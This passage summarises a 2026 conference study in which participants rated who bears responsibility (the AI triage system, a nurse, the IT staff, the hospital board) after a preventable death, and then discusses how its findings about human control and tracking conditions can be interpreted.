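Other researchers have asked members of the public whom they blame when AI contributes to a death. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, describes a project with about 3,700 participants and reports two of its experiments, which involved 780 people. Participants read about a hospital where an AI system called Astra sorts patients by urgency and misclassifies one, who dies a preventable death. They then rated the responsibility of the system, a nurse who operates it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

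The first experiment, with 260 people, varied the nurse's role. She either had to authorise each decision, could step in when necessary, or had no control once the system was running. The ratings were almost the same whether she had to authorise decisions or could step in, although regulators and scholars treat that distinction as important. When she had no control, the ratings for all three human parties changed, and hers changed the most.

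The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. When it failed them, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but their ratings of the nurse and the AI system hardly changed. The effects were clear but not large. Leaving aside the other differences between the scenarios, the conditions accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and about 3% in ratings of the board. The experiment varied tracking and tracing together, so we can't tell which made the difference.

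These results matter to anyone who writes rules for such systems, since people may not accept rules that assign blame in ways they find arbitrary. But the results are consistent with more than one way of drawing the boundary. Participants may have seen the nurse, the designers and the board as parts of one large mechanism with a fault near the top. Or they may have judged each party separately, and blamed the IT staff and the board for building and buying a bad system. The second explanation requires no boundary wider than each person's own mechanism and the consequences of that person's actions. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by varying only how closely the nurse and Astra work together, while keeping everyone's duties and knowledge the same. Even then, the study would show only where people draw the boundary, which might be the wrong place.
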